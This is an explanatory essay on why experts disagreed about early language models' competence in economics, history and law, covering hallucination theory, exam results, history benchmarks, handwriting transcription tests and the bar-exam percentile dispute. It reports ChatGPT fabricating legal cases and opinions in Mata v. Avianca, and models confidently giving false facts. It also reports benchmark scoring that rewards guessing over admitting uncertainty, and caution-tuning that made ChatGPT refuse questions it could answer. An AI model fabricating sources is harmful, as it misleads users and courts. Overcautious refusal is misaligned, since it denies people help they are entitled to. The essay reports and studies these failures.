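# Why experts disagreed about how competent early language models were in their own fields

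## The models that were judged and what the verdicts claimed

Early language models are the general-purpose text programs that appeared between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to o1-preview. ChatGPT is the best known. They wrote replies to questions and instructions in ordinary language, and the same program would attempt a legal brief, a diagnosis, a proof or a piece of software. Historians, lawyers, doctors, mathematicians and programmers tried them on their own work and published their conclusions. Their verdicts conflicted, often within the same profession and the same month.

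In March 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in roughly the top tenth of candidates. In a press release of 15 March, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Illinois Tech called this proof that a program can do complex legal work "on par with or better than humans". The same day, lawyers for the airline Avianca told a federal court in New York that they could not find most of the cases their opponents had cited. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), found that ChatGPT had made up the missing cases. The opposing lawyers had used an earlier model, since they filed the invented cases about two weeks before GPT-4 came out. Even so, a reader of the news that spring could find support for almost any opinion of what such software could do in a law office.

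### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its developers train a neural network, a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, by running it over an enormous body of documents and gradually changing the numbers so that it better predicts what comes next. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way, to predict the next token in a document, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process does not include looking up sources or checking statements.

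*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) answers the common claim that a language model is only autocomplete by noting that human speakers also produce one word at a time. What matters is how much the network had to learn to predict well, which its word-by-word output does not show.

The prompt, which is the text a user supplies, affects the quality of the answer a good deal. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly when given only an instruction, and 71.2% when solved examples were placed before each question, with no change to the model. OpenAI (2022) warned at ChatGPT's launch that the model might reply that it did not know the answer to a question, but answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

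After this training, a network continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. A second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI hired people to write sample conversations, playing both user and assistant, and then to rank alternative replies from the model. Further training pushed the model towards the kind of reply the rankers preferred.

### Fluent and false

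A fabrication, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is a fluent, confident statement, citation or quotation that a model has made up. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three titles, all plausible for a computer scientist, each with a different year and university. None of the answers had the right title or year.

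The statistics of the first training stage explain much of this. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a network trained on enough text rarely gets them wrong. Birthdays are arbitrary, so if a person's birthday appeared once or never in the training text, the network has little basis for choosing it from 365 possible dates. A legal citation has a highly regular form, but its volume and page numbers are arbitrary. A model can therefore get the form perfect and the content wrong, and a reader can't detect the error from the form.

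Kalai and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose someone mixes true statements with plausible false ones, half and half by weight, and there are N false ones. The model then has to sort the mixture, and a statement counts as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/N. Each false statement makes up 1/(2N) of the mixture. If the sorting lets a false statement through, the model must be giving that statement a probability above 1/N, which is more than twice its share. Leaving aside correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays, it follows that

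error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting.

A model will write falsehoods wherever it cannot tell true from false, even if its training text contained no errors. The paper derives a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the untuned model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for its failure to do so. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring, which developers use to compare models. MMLU, one of the most common, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; GPT-4 got 86.4% of them right and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, got 70.0%. Such scoring gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so a model that always guesses will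 outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers who tune for high scores therefore end up with models that guess. OpenAI's findings on GPT-4 partly fit this account. Before post-training, the model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, and post-training weakened the match.

Researchers disagree about how much hallucination can be reduced. The literature review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input with evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. The two findings are compatible, because a limit across all inputs still leaves plenty of room to cut errors on the questions people ask. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it is harder to make one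 that declines at the right moments and stays useful. OpenAI admitted at ChatGPT's launch that training the model to be more cautious also made it refuse questions it could answer.

### What the experts had in hand

- June 2020, GPT-3. Earlier systems typically needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task, as Brown and colleagues explain. GPT-3 took its task from the prompt, and human readers had trouble telling its news articles from human ones. OpenAI (2020) let selected developers and researchers try it in a private trial, free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in November of the following year.
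- June 2021, Copilot. GitHub (2021), a company that hosts programmers' code, opened a limited preview of a tool that suggests whole lines or functions as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, an OpenAI model whose training data held far more source code than GPT-3's. The preview was free. A year later GitHub (2022) opened the tool to all developers at $10 a month, and exempted verified students and maintainers of popular open-source projects.
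- November 2022, ChatGPT. This was a model of the GPT-3.5 series in the form of a conversation, so that a user could ask follow-up questions without writing any code. It was free. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), the company added a $20 monthly subscription in February for faster replies and access at busy times, and kept the free version.
- March 2023, GPT-4. It brought much higher scores on most exams and, by OpenAI's account, fewer fabrications. Paying subscribers got it with a cap on use, and developers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI's own services offered no free access to it at launch.
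- September 2024, o1-preview. OpenAI (2024) trained this model to work through a problem at length before replying, trying different strategies and correcting mistakes. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the company reported 83% for its new reasoning model and 13% for GPT-4o, its general-purpose model of the time. Only paying users could select o1-preview, at first for 30 messages a week.

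In the year after GPT-4's release, the name ChatGPT covered both the free GPT-3.5 and the paid GPT-4. A verdict on "ChatGPT" from that year that doesn't specify a version could be based on either model.

### Three claims in one verdict

An expert who says that ChatGPT "can't do economics" might mean that it failed an exam last week, that it would fail other exams, or that later models will fail them too. The first is a *description*, a claim about how the model did on the tasks the expert tried. The second is an *extension*, a claim about how the same model would do on other tasks. The third is a *forecast*, a claim about how later models will do.

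Economics lies outside the five professions, but it offers an unusually well-documented example. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT the labour economics exam that his students at George Mason University had just taken, and reported the result in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. He had predicted a C-minus. He graded the answers himself, knowing that ChatGPT had written them, and gave them a total of 31 out of 100, a D. He published every answer with his mark and his reason for it. On a question about licensing car mechanics, he gave zero because the answer missed that licensing raises wages by cutting the supply of mechanics.

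Caplan concluded from the result that the AI was not yet as good at economics as most of his department's students. In *AI Bet!*, he then bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of Caplan's midterms by 30 January 2029. He made the bet because he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and he saw no strong reason to treat this one as an exception.

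Three months later, a reader of Caplan's blog gave GPT-4 the same exam. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan scored it at 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected a C that year and a B in three years. He suspected at first that his own blog post, which included the model answers, was in the training data. Friends who knew the field told him that there was no new training data. His suspicion became much less plausible when, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he gave the model 74 out of 90 on a different exam, where 50 was enough for an A.

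ChatGPT's January answers still deserved a D by Caplan's marking, regardless of what a later model could do, but his timetable for progress proved wrong within three months. The bet was still open, and he declined to concede it, though he put his chance of winning at 10 to 15%.

*GPT-4 Fails Economics*, by a professor at the University of Rochester, reported that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from the final exams of a second-year course. The older ChatGPT had scored zero. GPT-4 had therefore earned an A from one economics professor and almost nothing from another. Both grades can be accurate, but neither exam supports a general statement about GPT-4 and economics. OpenAI had found similar unevenness in its own tests, where GPT-4 reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination but fell below the 5th on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

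Some experts deliberately reported how a model performed without inferring broader competence. For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), researchers copied ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam sheet and mixed it with those of 200 students, so the graders did not know which was ChatGPT's. It narrowly passed, with 20.5 points out of 40. The researchers called this impressive but declined to conclude that ChatGPT understood computer science, because its training data might have included similar questions. *Caveat Lector* (2024) similarly argues that a single pass on the bar exam gives limited insight into how a model would handle real legal problems. Illinois Tech had generalized from the exam to legal work at large the day after GPT-4 came out.

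Each claim needs different evidence. Checking a description means re-examining the answers, the grading and the people the expert compared the model with. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a later re-analysis of the bar exam result, which lowered GPT-4's percentile by changing the comparison group. Checking an extension requires results from the same model on other tasks, preferably ones closer to daily practice. Forecasts can only be checked against later models, and by late 2026 there have been enough of them to judge many of the forecasts that experts made between 2020 and 2024. The sections on the five professions assess the three claims separately, since an expert can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

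The verdicts may have differed for four reasons. The experts may have tried different tasks, and the models were much better at some tasks than others. They may have used different models, or put different amounts of effort into getting good work out of them. Some may have been better able to notice errors in a fluent answer. Or their professions may have had different standards for what counts as good enough.

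## How historians judged the models

In the winter of 2024–25, Benjamin Breen, a history professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote that the leading language models were now very good historians. Within the previous two months, the team behind Seshat, a large databank of facts about past societies, had announced that the models were surprisingly bad at history. Breen and the Seshat team had both tested GPT-4o.

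### Breen's research assistant

Breen, who writes the newsletter Res Obscura, formed his verdict from tests he began in 2023. That autumn, for the newsletter's *Translating Latin demonology manuals with GPT-4 and Claude*, he picked a random passage from a 1599 Latin manual on demons by the Jesuit Martin del Rio and pasted in the text as Google Books had scanned it, errors included. The passage discusses the "noonday demon" of Psalm 91 and quotes Hebrew and Greek. GPT-4's translation helped him make sense of it but made mistakes with the Hebrew. He thought Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot built on GPT-4, did a little better, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did best.

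Breen says he reads Latin at an intermediate level, and the translations contain problems that he didn't mention. The scan misread the old long *s* in *incursu* ("attack") as an *f*, producing the non-word *incurfu*. Bing Chat translated this as "from the bending [of the sun]" and cited a dictionary. Claude translated it as "incursion", which fits. Bing Chat's version attributes a story about Libyan monsters to Dion's *Libyan History*, while Claude's attributes it to a "Dionysius of Libya", so at least one is wrong.

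Breen could judge translations from Portuguese more reliably because he reads it well. GPT-4 translated a page from a 1707 book of medical cases, about a woman whose work applying mercury ointments had paralysed her, and he judged the translation to be as good as a human expert's. He also had Claude list the kinds of demon in long stretches of del Rio's book, with page numbers, some of which were wrong. He concluded that a model would be a tool rather than a replacement, and could act as a research assistant who reads many languages and supplies leads.

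A more systematic test supports the part about translation. In *LLM-based Machine Translation and Summarization for Latin*, Volk, Fischer and colleagues tried GPT-4 on sixteenth-century letters and found that it translated them clearly better than earlier software. Its summaries of the Latin came close to those the letters' editors had published.

By January 2025, Breen was making a stronger claim about newer models. *The leading AI models are now good historians*, on his blog Res Obscura, describes three case studies.

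In the first, GPT-4o transcribed and translated a paragraph of handwritten Italian from Urbano Monte's sixteenth-century world map. The handwriting was unusually legible, and Breen had given the model standing instructions for historical work. He first reported a couple of small errors in the transcription, then corrected the count to about half a dozen in a footnote. None changed the meaning of a word, and many came from replacing old spellings with modern ones. The model also suggested further reading, including a book that was new to him. He recalled that a year earlier ChatGPT had either invented sources or recommended terrible ones.

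The second case was a page from a book of medical recipes written in Mexico in the 1770s. Breen gave it to o1, the full release of the model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024, and asked for a transcription, a translation and an analysis of the imagery without providing any context. The model misread "physical explanation" as "poetic explanation" and missed part of the doctor's name. It also suggested a date in the late seventeenth or early eighteenth century, which was decades too early, though Breen didn't mention the error. It described an object on a drawn man's chest as a heart or medallion. Breen thinks the man is a physician holding a portable medicine chest, but he hadn't noticed the object until he read o1's description.

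For the third case, Breen pasted in notes for a book he was writing, mostly quotations from the philosopher William James about the statistician Francis Galton, and asked for new interpretations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote mostly about its own possible flaws. The o1 model proposed sensible archival research and, when he pressed for bolder arguments, eight frameworks. One presented James as defending a private inner self against Galton's averages. Breen found this fairly close to the level his own book had reached. He also found it well informed and predictable, very similar to what a first-year doctoral student might write.

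Breen published long extracts from the models' answers, so readers could check much of his description. His general conclusion had less support, because three tasks he chose himself can't establish that a model is a good historian overall, and he seems to have recognized this. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) preserved the original title of Breen's post in *The leading AI models are now very good historians*. Breen's title now says "good historians", and his subtitle begins "... in specific domains".

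Breen expected transcription, translation and image analysis to keep improving, but thought the models might have an inherent upper limit near the level of a doctoral student. He reasoned that their design, their training data and the people who train them all pull the output towards the median view. He thought a model better than any living historian was a "multi-decade prospect" that would probably need robots to supply sensory and social experience.

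### The HiST-LLM test

The unfavourable verdict came from *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, for which Hauser, Kondor and colleagues tested seven models in August 2024. They presented the results that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their questions came from the Seshat database, which since 2011 has recorded whether past societies had such things as writing, law courts or war dogs. The benchmark uses about 36,000 of these records, covering about 600 societies, mostly between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution. Research assistants supervised by established scholars drew each record from published scholarship and wrote down the reasoning behind it. Outside experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the records.

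Each question names a society, a span of years and a characteristic. One asks about professional military officers in the early French kingdom between 987 and 1150. The model has to choose one of four answers:

- *Present*: the evidence shows that the society had the characteristic.
- *Inferred present*: direct evidence is thin, but indirect evidence suggests that it did.
- *Inferred absent*: direct evidence is thin, but indirect evidence suggests that it did not.
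- *Absent*: the evidence shows that it did not.

The right answer for the French officers is "inferred present", because the constable, one of the four great officers of the crown, held a military post.

To choose among these options, a model has to know the fact and guess how Seshat's staff classified the evidence for it. Two of the worked examples that the models received with their questions show how fine the distinctions between classifications can be. One asks whether rituals in Tokugawa Japan involved fasting, and the other asks whether rituals in the Akkadian Empire carried a risk of death. Both answers are based on the lack of any mention in the sources. Seshat has "inferred absent" for Japan and "absent" for Akkad, but a historian who knew both periods well could easily have swapped the two.

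Hauser and colleagues scored the answers by balanced accuracy. This takes the questions whose right answer is "present", finds the share the model got right, does the same for the other three answers, and averages the four shares:

balanced accuracy = (share right for *present* + *inferred present* + *inferred absent* + *absent*) / 4

The averaging matters because 47% of the right answers are "present". A model that always answered "present" would get those questions right, but its balanced accuracy would be (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%, the same as for random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo, a later and cheaper version of GPT-4, had the highest balanced accuracy, at 46%. GPT-4o got 44.7%, and the smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama, got 33.6%. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, GPT-4 Turbo's plain accuracy was about 53%, not far above the 47% a model would get by always answering "present".

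The difficulty of telling evidence from inference doesn't fully explain the models' low scores. When the team scored only the categories "present" and "absent", GPT-4 Turbo got 60% and GPT-4o 63%, against 50% for guessing. The wording of the prompt may also have lowered the scores. The general instructions printed in the paper's appendix use the letter B for "absent", but each question uses it for "inferred present". The worked examples use the same lettering as the questions, which should have limited the confusion.

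The team expected gaps between regions, because historians have written far more about some places than others. GPT-4 Turbo did worst on Oceania (38.0%) and sub-Saharan Africa (42.6%), and best on Latin America (49.2%). Europe came sixth of the eight regions, with 44.4%. Scores also fell towards the present, from 55% for 8000–6000 BCE to 39% for the period after 1500 CE.

The researchers claimed more in public than these figures support. Peter Turchin, who leads Seshat, said that the models were much more limited on societies outside North America and Western Europe, but GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on Latin America, North Africa and most of Asia than on Europe. He made the comment in *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, a press article from Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of the researchers work. He also said that models do very poorly in some fields "compared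 to humans", and his colleague Maria del Rio-Chanona concluded that they were not yet up to PhD-level historical inquiry.

No historian took the test, and Hauser and colleagues leave a human benchmark to future work, so nobody knows what an expert would score. A full score would mean matching the pooled notes of many people who could consult libraries. Historians specialise, and an authority on Tokugawa Japan would probably struggle with questions about the Akkadian Empire if she had to answer from memory. The team is right that the models recalled Seshat's records poorly, but the result doesn't extend to historical inquiry, because the test gave the models no sources to read and didn't ask them to make an argument.

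Soon after Breen's post, some readers took the HiST-LLM results as a rebuttal. Willison pointed out that the model was given the source document or notes in all three of Breen's case studies, while the benchmark tested recall. GPT-4o could therefore be good at reading a page of Italian and bad at recalling whether a Bronze Age society had hereditary elites.

### Handwriting, model by model

Transcription is the easiest part of Breen's verdict to check because it has a right answer. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, and his colleague Lianne Leddy have tested successive models on the same 50 handwritten English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. These letters, minutes, journals and legal papers total about 10,000 words.

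Historians measure transcription errors in two ways. The *character error rate* is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or change to get the correct text, as a percentage of the correct text's length. The *word error rate* is the same measure for words, and is higher because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. A strict count includes every difference, while a lenient one leaves out things like punctuation and capitals, which are often ambiguous in old documents.

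Humphries published the first four rows of this table in November 2025, in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* on Generative History, and the last row in 2026. Gemini is Google's family of models.

| Model | Characters, strict | Words, strict | Characters, lenient | Words, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model at the time | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |
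| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.45% | 15.65% | 7.47% | 9.88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with two other models and a human checker | 1.25% | 3.53% | 0.23% | 0.33% |

Eighteen months before Gemini 3, Gemini 1.5 got about one word in five wrong. For comparison, Humphries cites a study from the 1980s in which experienced typists got 0.95% of characters wrong and novices 3.2%. Those typists were copying typewritten pages, which are easier to read than handwriting. He concluded that Gemini 3 had solved handwriting recognition for English.

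The remaining errors resemble those in Breen's Italian example. In about 61% of its mistakes, Gemini 3 replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as a standard spelling or capital letter. In Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries found a way to catch most of the remaining errors. He had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe the same pages and marked every word on which either of them differed from Gemini 3 Pro. A person then had to check only about 4% of the text, and this caught 106 of the 139 errors. In the other 33 cases all three models had made the same mistake, such as writing "Moose" where the author had put "Mooss". None of the transcripts contained invented passages, which models had sometimes produced a couple of years earlier.

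The test set is small and entirely in English. One reader of the newsletter reported that Gemini sometimes skips lines. Another reported that no other model comes close to it on Polish handwriting, which would weaken the three-way check for Polish. Humphries also got his figures through Google's developer interface, with carefully chosen settings, and warned that the ordinary Gemini app behaves very differently.

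Humphries has made a larger claim, about reasoning, on narrower evidence. Generative History's *The Sugar Loaf Test* concerns a merchant's ledger that he had photographed in an archive in Albany, New York, and that had probably never been online. One entry records a loaf of sugar with the figures "14 5 @ 1/4 0 19 1". The price is 1 shilling and 4 pence (16 pence), and the total is 19 shillings and 1 penny (229 pence). Dividing 229 by 16 gives 14.3125, which is 14 pounds and 5 ounces. So the "14 5" is a weight and the price is per pound, although neither is marked on the page. Gemini 3 worked this out in all 20 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 misread both the weight and the price in the answer that Humphries printed.

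Humphries then told Gemini 3, falsely, that the prices were in an invented currency. In about half the runs, it replied that the sums only worked in pounds, shillings and pence. If such results hold up, he wrote, historians could come to trust models much as they trust trained people. One ledger is little evidence for such a broad claim, and he added that others need to repeat the test more widely before anyone draws firm conclusions.

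### Newer models, harder history

Favourable and unfavourable verdicts have continued side by side. To explain why, Daniel Hutchinson compared five tests of historical ability in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026). He found that scores collapse when researchers remove questions the models may have seen in training, when the subject moves from Western to global history, and when open answers replace multiple choice. He concluded that models are good at recognising patterns but cannot yet reason historically.

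HiST-LLM only partly fits this account. It covers global history and models scored low on it, but its questions are multiple choice and Europe was among the regions where they did worse. Two tests with open-ended answers, published later in 2026, also complicate the account.

For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations Chinese dynasties used to choose officials for some 1,300 years, along with 10,891 scoring criteria. A language model applied the criteria, and its marks correlated at 0.77 with those of human experts. The team tested 18 models, all from 2025. The best scored 28 out of 100 on defining terms, stating facts and reasoning about evidence, and GPT-5.2 scored 11. The prompt made a large difference to some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 13 to 26 with a prompt designed for professional work.

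The team also tested about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The best models were competitive with them on the reasoning questions and on writing an examination essay in the classical style, even though the models' scores look like the collapse that Hutchinson describes. At defining terms and stating facts, the best models were far behind historians who could consult books. Compared with experts, then, the models were weakest in precise knowledge, and the researchers recommended them as assistants, much as Breen had in 2023. The models also reasoned poorly when they had to bring together conflicting scholarly views. Nearly every model did worst on those criteria, and none met more than 23% of them.

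Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the Polish school-leaving examination in history for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which includes short answers and essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. GPT-4o, which had scored below 50% on HiST-LLM, placed between the 94th and 97th percentiles of candidates. The examinations and their answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training, and outscoring school-leavers is much easier than outscoring professors. Still, the scores did not fall sharply when the models had to write their own answers. Most models did worse on Polish than on world history, by up to 10.8 percentage points, although the gap was negligible for the top two.

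Models lost marks on questions that required them to consider who wrote a document and when. One question gave two fragments of a chronicle and asked which described later events. Six of the eight models failed it in every run because they compared the contents and ignored the author's circumstances. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both from 2026. Hutchinson submitted his article before then, in November 2025, so his general claim about reasoning may already have been too strong when it appeared.

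### Which forecasts have held up

Breen's forecast about transcription came true within a year. His forecast of a ceiling is much harder to assess. One result from the Polish essays supports it. Some topics proposed a thesis that a well-informed candidate should have rejected, and the models often agreed with it anyway, the sort of conventional answer Breen predicted. But GPT-5.4 wrongly agreed in 67% of such runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 11%. A limit built into all language models ought to affect them more evenly, so the difference probably comes more from how each company trains its models.

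Under the examiners' marking scheme, essays that argued for the wrong side scored almost the same as the others, averaging 14.68 points out of 15 against 14.69. Breen asked whether a model can produce an interpretation that other historians would find new. An examination marked this way can't answer that, and neither can a test of recall or a transcription score. To check his forecast, historians would have to judge interpretations by models and by colleagues without knowing which was which.

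## How lawyers judged the models

Law professors had tried a blind comparison of that kind within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, January 2023), one of four University of Minnesota professors had ChatGPT answer the final exams of four law courses, using the same standard prompts throughout and no editing. The other three graded its papers mixed in with their students' papers, without knowing which were which. The Taxation exam was all multiple choice, so it needed no blind grading.

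### A pass at the bottom of the class

ChatGPT passed all four courses, with an average of C+. It also came last or close to last in each one.

| Course | Grade | Rank in class |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | B- | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | C- | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | C- | 75th of 75 |

The law school's grading rules explain why it was accurate to write both that ChatGPT could earn a law degree and that nobody in Torts did worse. Minnesota sets a class average of about B+, and its instructors rarely give a D or an F, so even the worst paper in Torts earned a C-. A student who earned ChatGPT's grades throughout law school would be on academic probation but could still graduate. The students it was compared with were also strong, since 99% of the school's 2022 graduates passed the bar exam on the first attempt.

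ChatGPT was good at stating rules. It gave a solid explanation of a notoriously difficult provision of ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. It was much worse at noticing which rules applied to a set of facts, the main skill that law school essays test. On one constitutional law question, it clearly identified only one of five issues. It often stated the right rule and then didn't apply it to the facts. On Taxation questions that needed arithmetic, it got 8 of 29 right, about what random guessing would give.

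The professors knew that ChatGPT made up citations and warned readers about it. When they told it not to fabricate cases, it mostly named real ones. They suspected this worked because constitutional cases are so widely discussed. Even then, ChatGPT relied heavily on a case from outside the course that had the same name as one on the list they had given it.

They expected lawyers to use such models to write first drafts and generate arguments, but not yet to hand over finding legal sources and reasoning from them.

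### The bar exam dispute

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states share, has 400 points in three parts. The paper behind Illinois Tech's announcement of March 2023 was by Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor there, Michael Bommarito and two co-authors from Casetext, a legal software company. Its final version gives these scores:

| Part | What candidates do | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
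|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions in 6 hours | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 6 questions in 3 hours | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance test | 2 writing tasks in 3 hours, from supplied documents | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | | 400 | 297 | 213 |

The passing score on the Uniform Bar Exam runs from 260 to 273, depending on the state. GPT-4 would have passed in every state that uses the exam, while the older ChatGPT, which had just passed four courses at Minnesota, would have failed in all of them by a wide margin.

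A computer marked the multiple-choice part. Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the rest together. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers that state bars publish, debated each score and tried to err on the low side. They knew the answers were GPT-4's. They sent selected answers to other lawyers, who gave the same scores or higher. They gave the model each essay's sub-questions one at a time because it then wrote in more detail. GPT-4's worst answers included one on dividing up the assets of an invalid trust and one on the Rule Against Perpetuities, an old property rule that many law students also get wrong.

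Casetext had a commercial interest in the result because it had recently launched CoCounsel, a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4. Pablo Arredondo, a Casetext co-founder who co-wrote the paper, described the model's abilities in LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) as "nothing short of a new age in the practice of law".

Little evidence supported the claim that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of bar exam candidates. OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the figure, and the draft of Katz's paper mentioned it only in a footnote, citing a percentile chart "generally available online". Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, set out to trace and recalculate the figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). Martínez at first accepted GPT-4's score and changed only the group of test-takers it was compared with.

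The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, but Illinois used to publish charts for its own similar exam. Its chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower, so the same score earns a higher percentile in February than in July. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

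About 23% of July candidates are repeaters too, so Martínez next estimated how first-time candidates score. Their average on the multiple-choice part is 143.8 out of 200. Examiners scale the written parts to have roughly the same average, so he doubled the figure to get 287.6 out of 400. The spread of scores isn't public either, but he could work it out from New York's pass rate if he assumed that scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution:

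standard deviation = (passing score − average) / z

Here *z* is the point on the standard normal curve below which the share of failing candidates lies. His results imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. OpenAI had put GPT-4's score at 298, one point above Katz's figure, which places it at

(298 − 287.6) / 34 ≈ 0.3

standard deviations above the average first-time candidate. About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so GPT-4 comes out at the 62nd percentile. Finally, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common passing score, to compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers.

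| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the whole exam in the last row, the paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its method produces the 45th, as shown in its table. The estimates for first-time candidates assume a normal distribution, while the drop from February to July comes directly from the Illinois charts.

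Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism. They told Reuters, in *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that the 90th percentile was if anything conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, when law students had probably learned more. Neither reason addresses the main objection, since most candidates in a February sitting before the pandemic were also repeating the exam. The abstract of their final paper, from April 2024, gives the score and the passing thresholds but no percentile.

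Martínez then repeated the multiple-choice test, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right, against 75.7% in the original. Its score varied more with the prompt: when simply asked to answer the question, it got 70.9%, which would put it at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates on that part. With worked examples and the best settings, it got 79.5%, or the 87th percentile.

Martínez had less confidence in the essay marks. Official graders work from a detailed rubric, train for the task and mark without knowing whose essay they have, and Katz's team had done none of this. The sample answers the team used for comparison came from candidates who had passed, but nobody knew what marks those answers had received. Martínez estimated that lowering GPT-4's written score by 9 points would take it from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates on that half of the exam. He accepted that the marks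 would have to be wildly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed.

Even a corrected percentile is a weak guide to legal skill. In Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez pointed out that candidates gain nothing by scoring above the pass mark. He compared them to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and don't train to run it faster. The exam also tests general principles rather than the law of any one state. Katz himself told Wilkins, in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, that he didn't "really care about the bar exam, per se". For him it was a vivid way to show that the model could do some of the tasks lawyers do, a claim that goes beyond the exam result.

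### Cases that did not exist

On 1 March 2023, a few weeks after the Minnesota professors' warning about citations, the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed their brief. Their client said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, who had practised in state courts for about 30 years, used ChatGPT to research an unfamiliar question of federal law, whether a bankruptcy pauses the deadline for such claims. According to Castel's order, he looked up one of the cases it gave him, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, could not find it, and cited it anyway. He supposed that ChatGPT was finding it somewhere, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

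When the court demanded the full decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* opinion named a panel of real judges and had a properly formatted citation, but its docket number and citation belonged to other cases. At least five of the decisions it cited did not exist under the names and references given. The opinion began with a claim over a man's death, then described another man who had missed a flight because of overbooking. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The errors were in names, numbers and holdings, where one would expect them given the statistics of the model's training.

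Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and made the lawyers write to each judge whose name was on a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool. He objected that they had not checked its output and had stood by the fake cases after the court questioned them.

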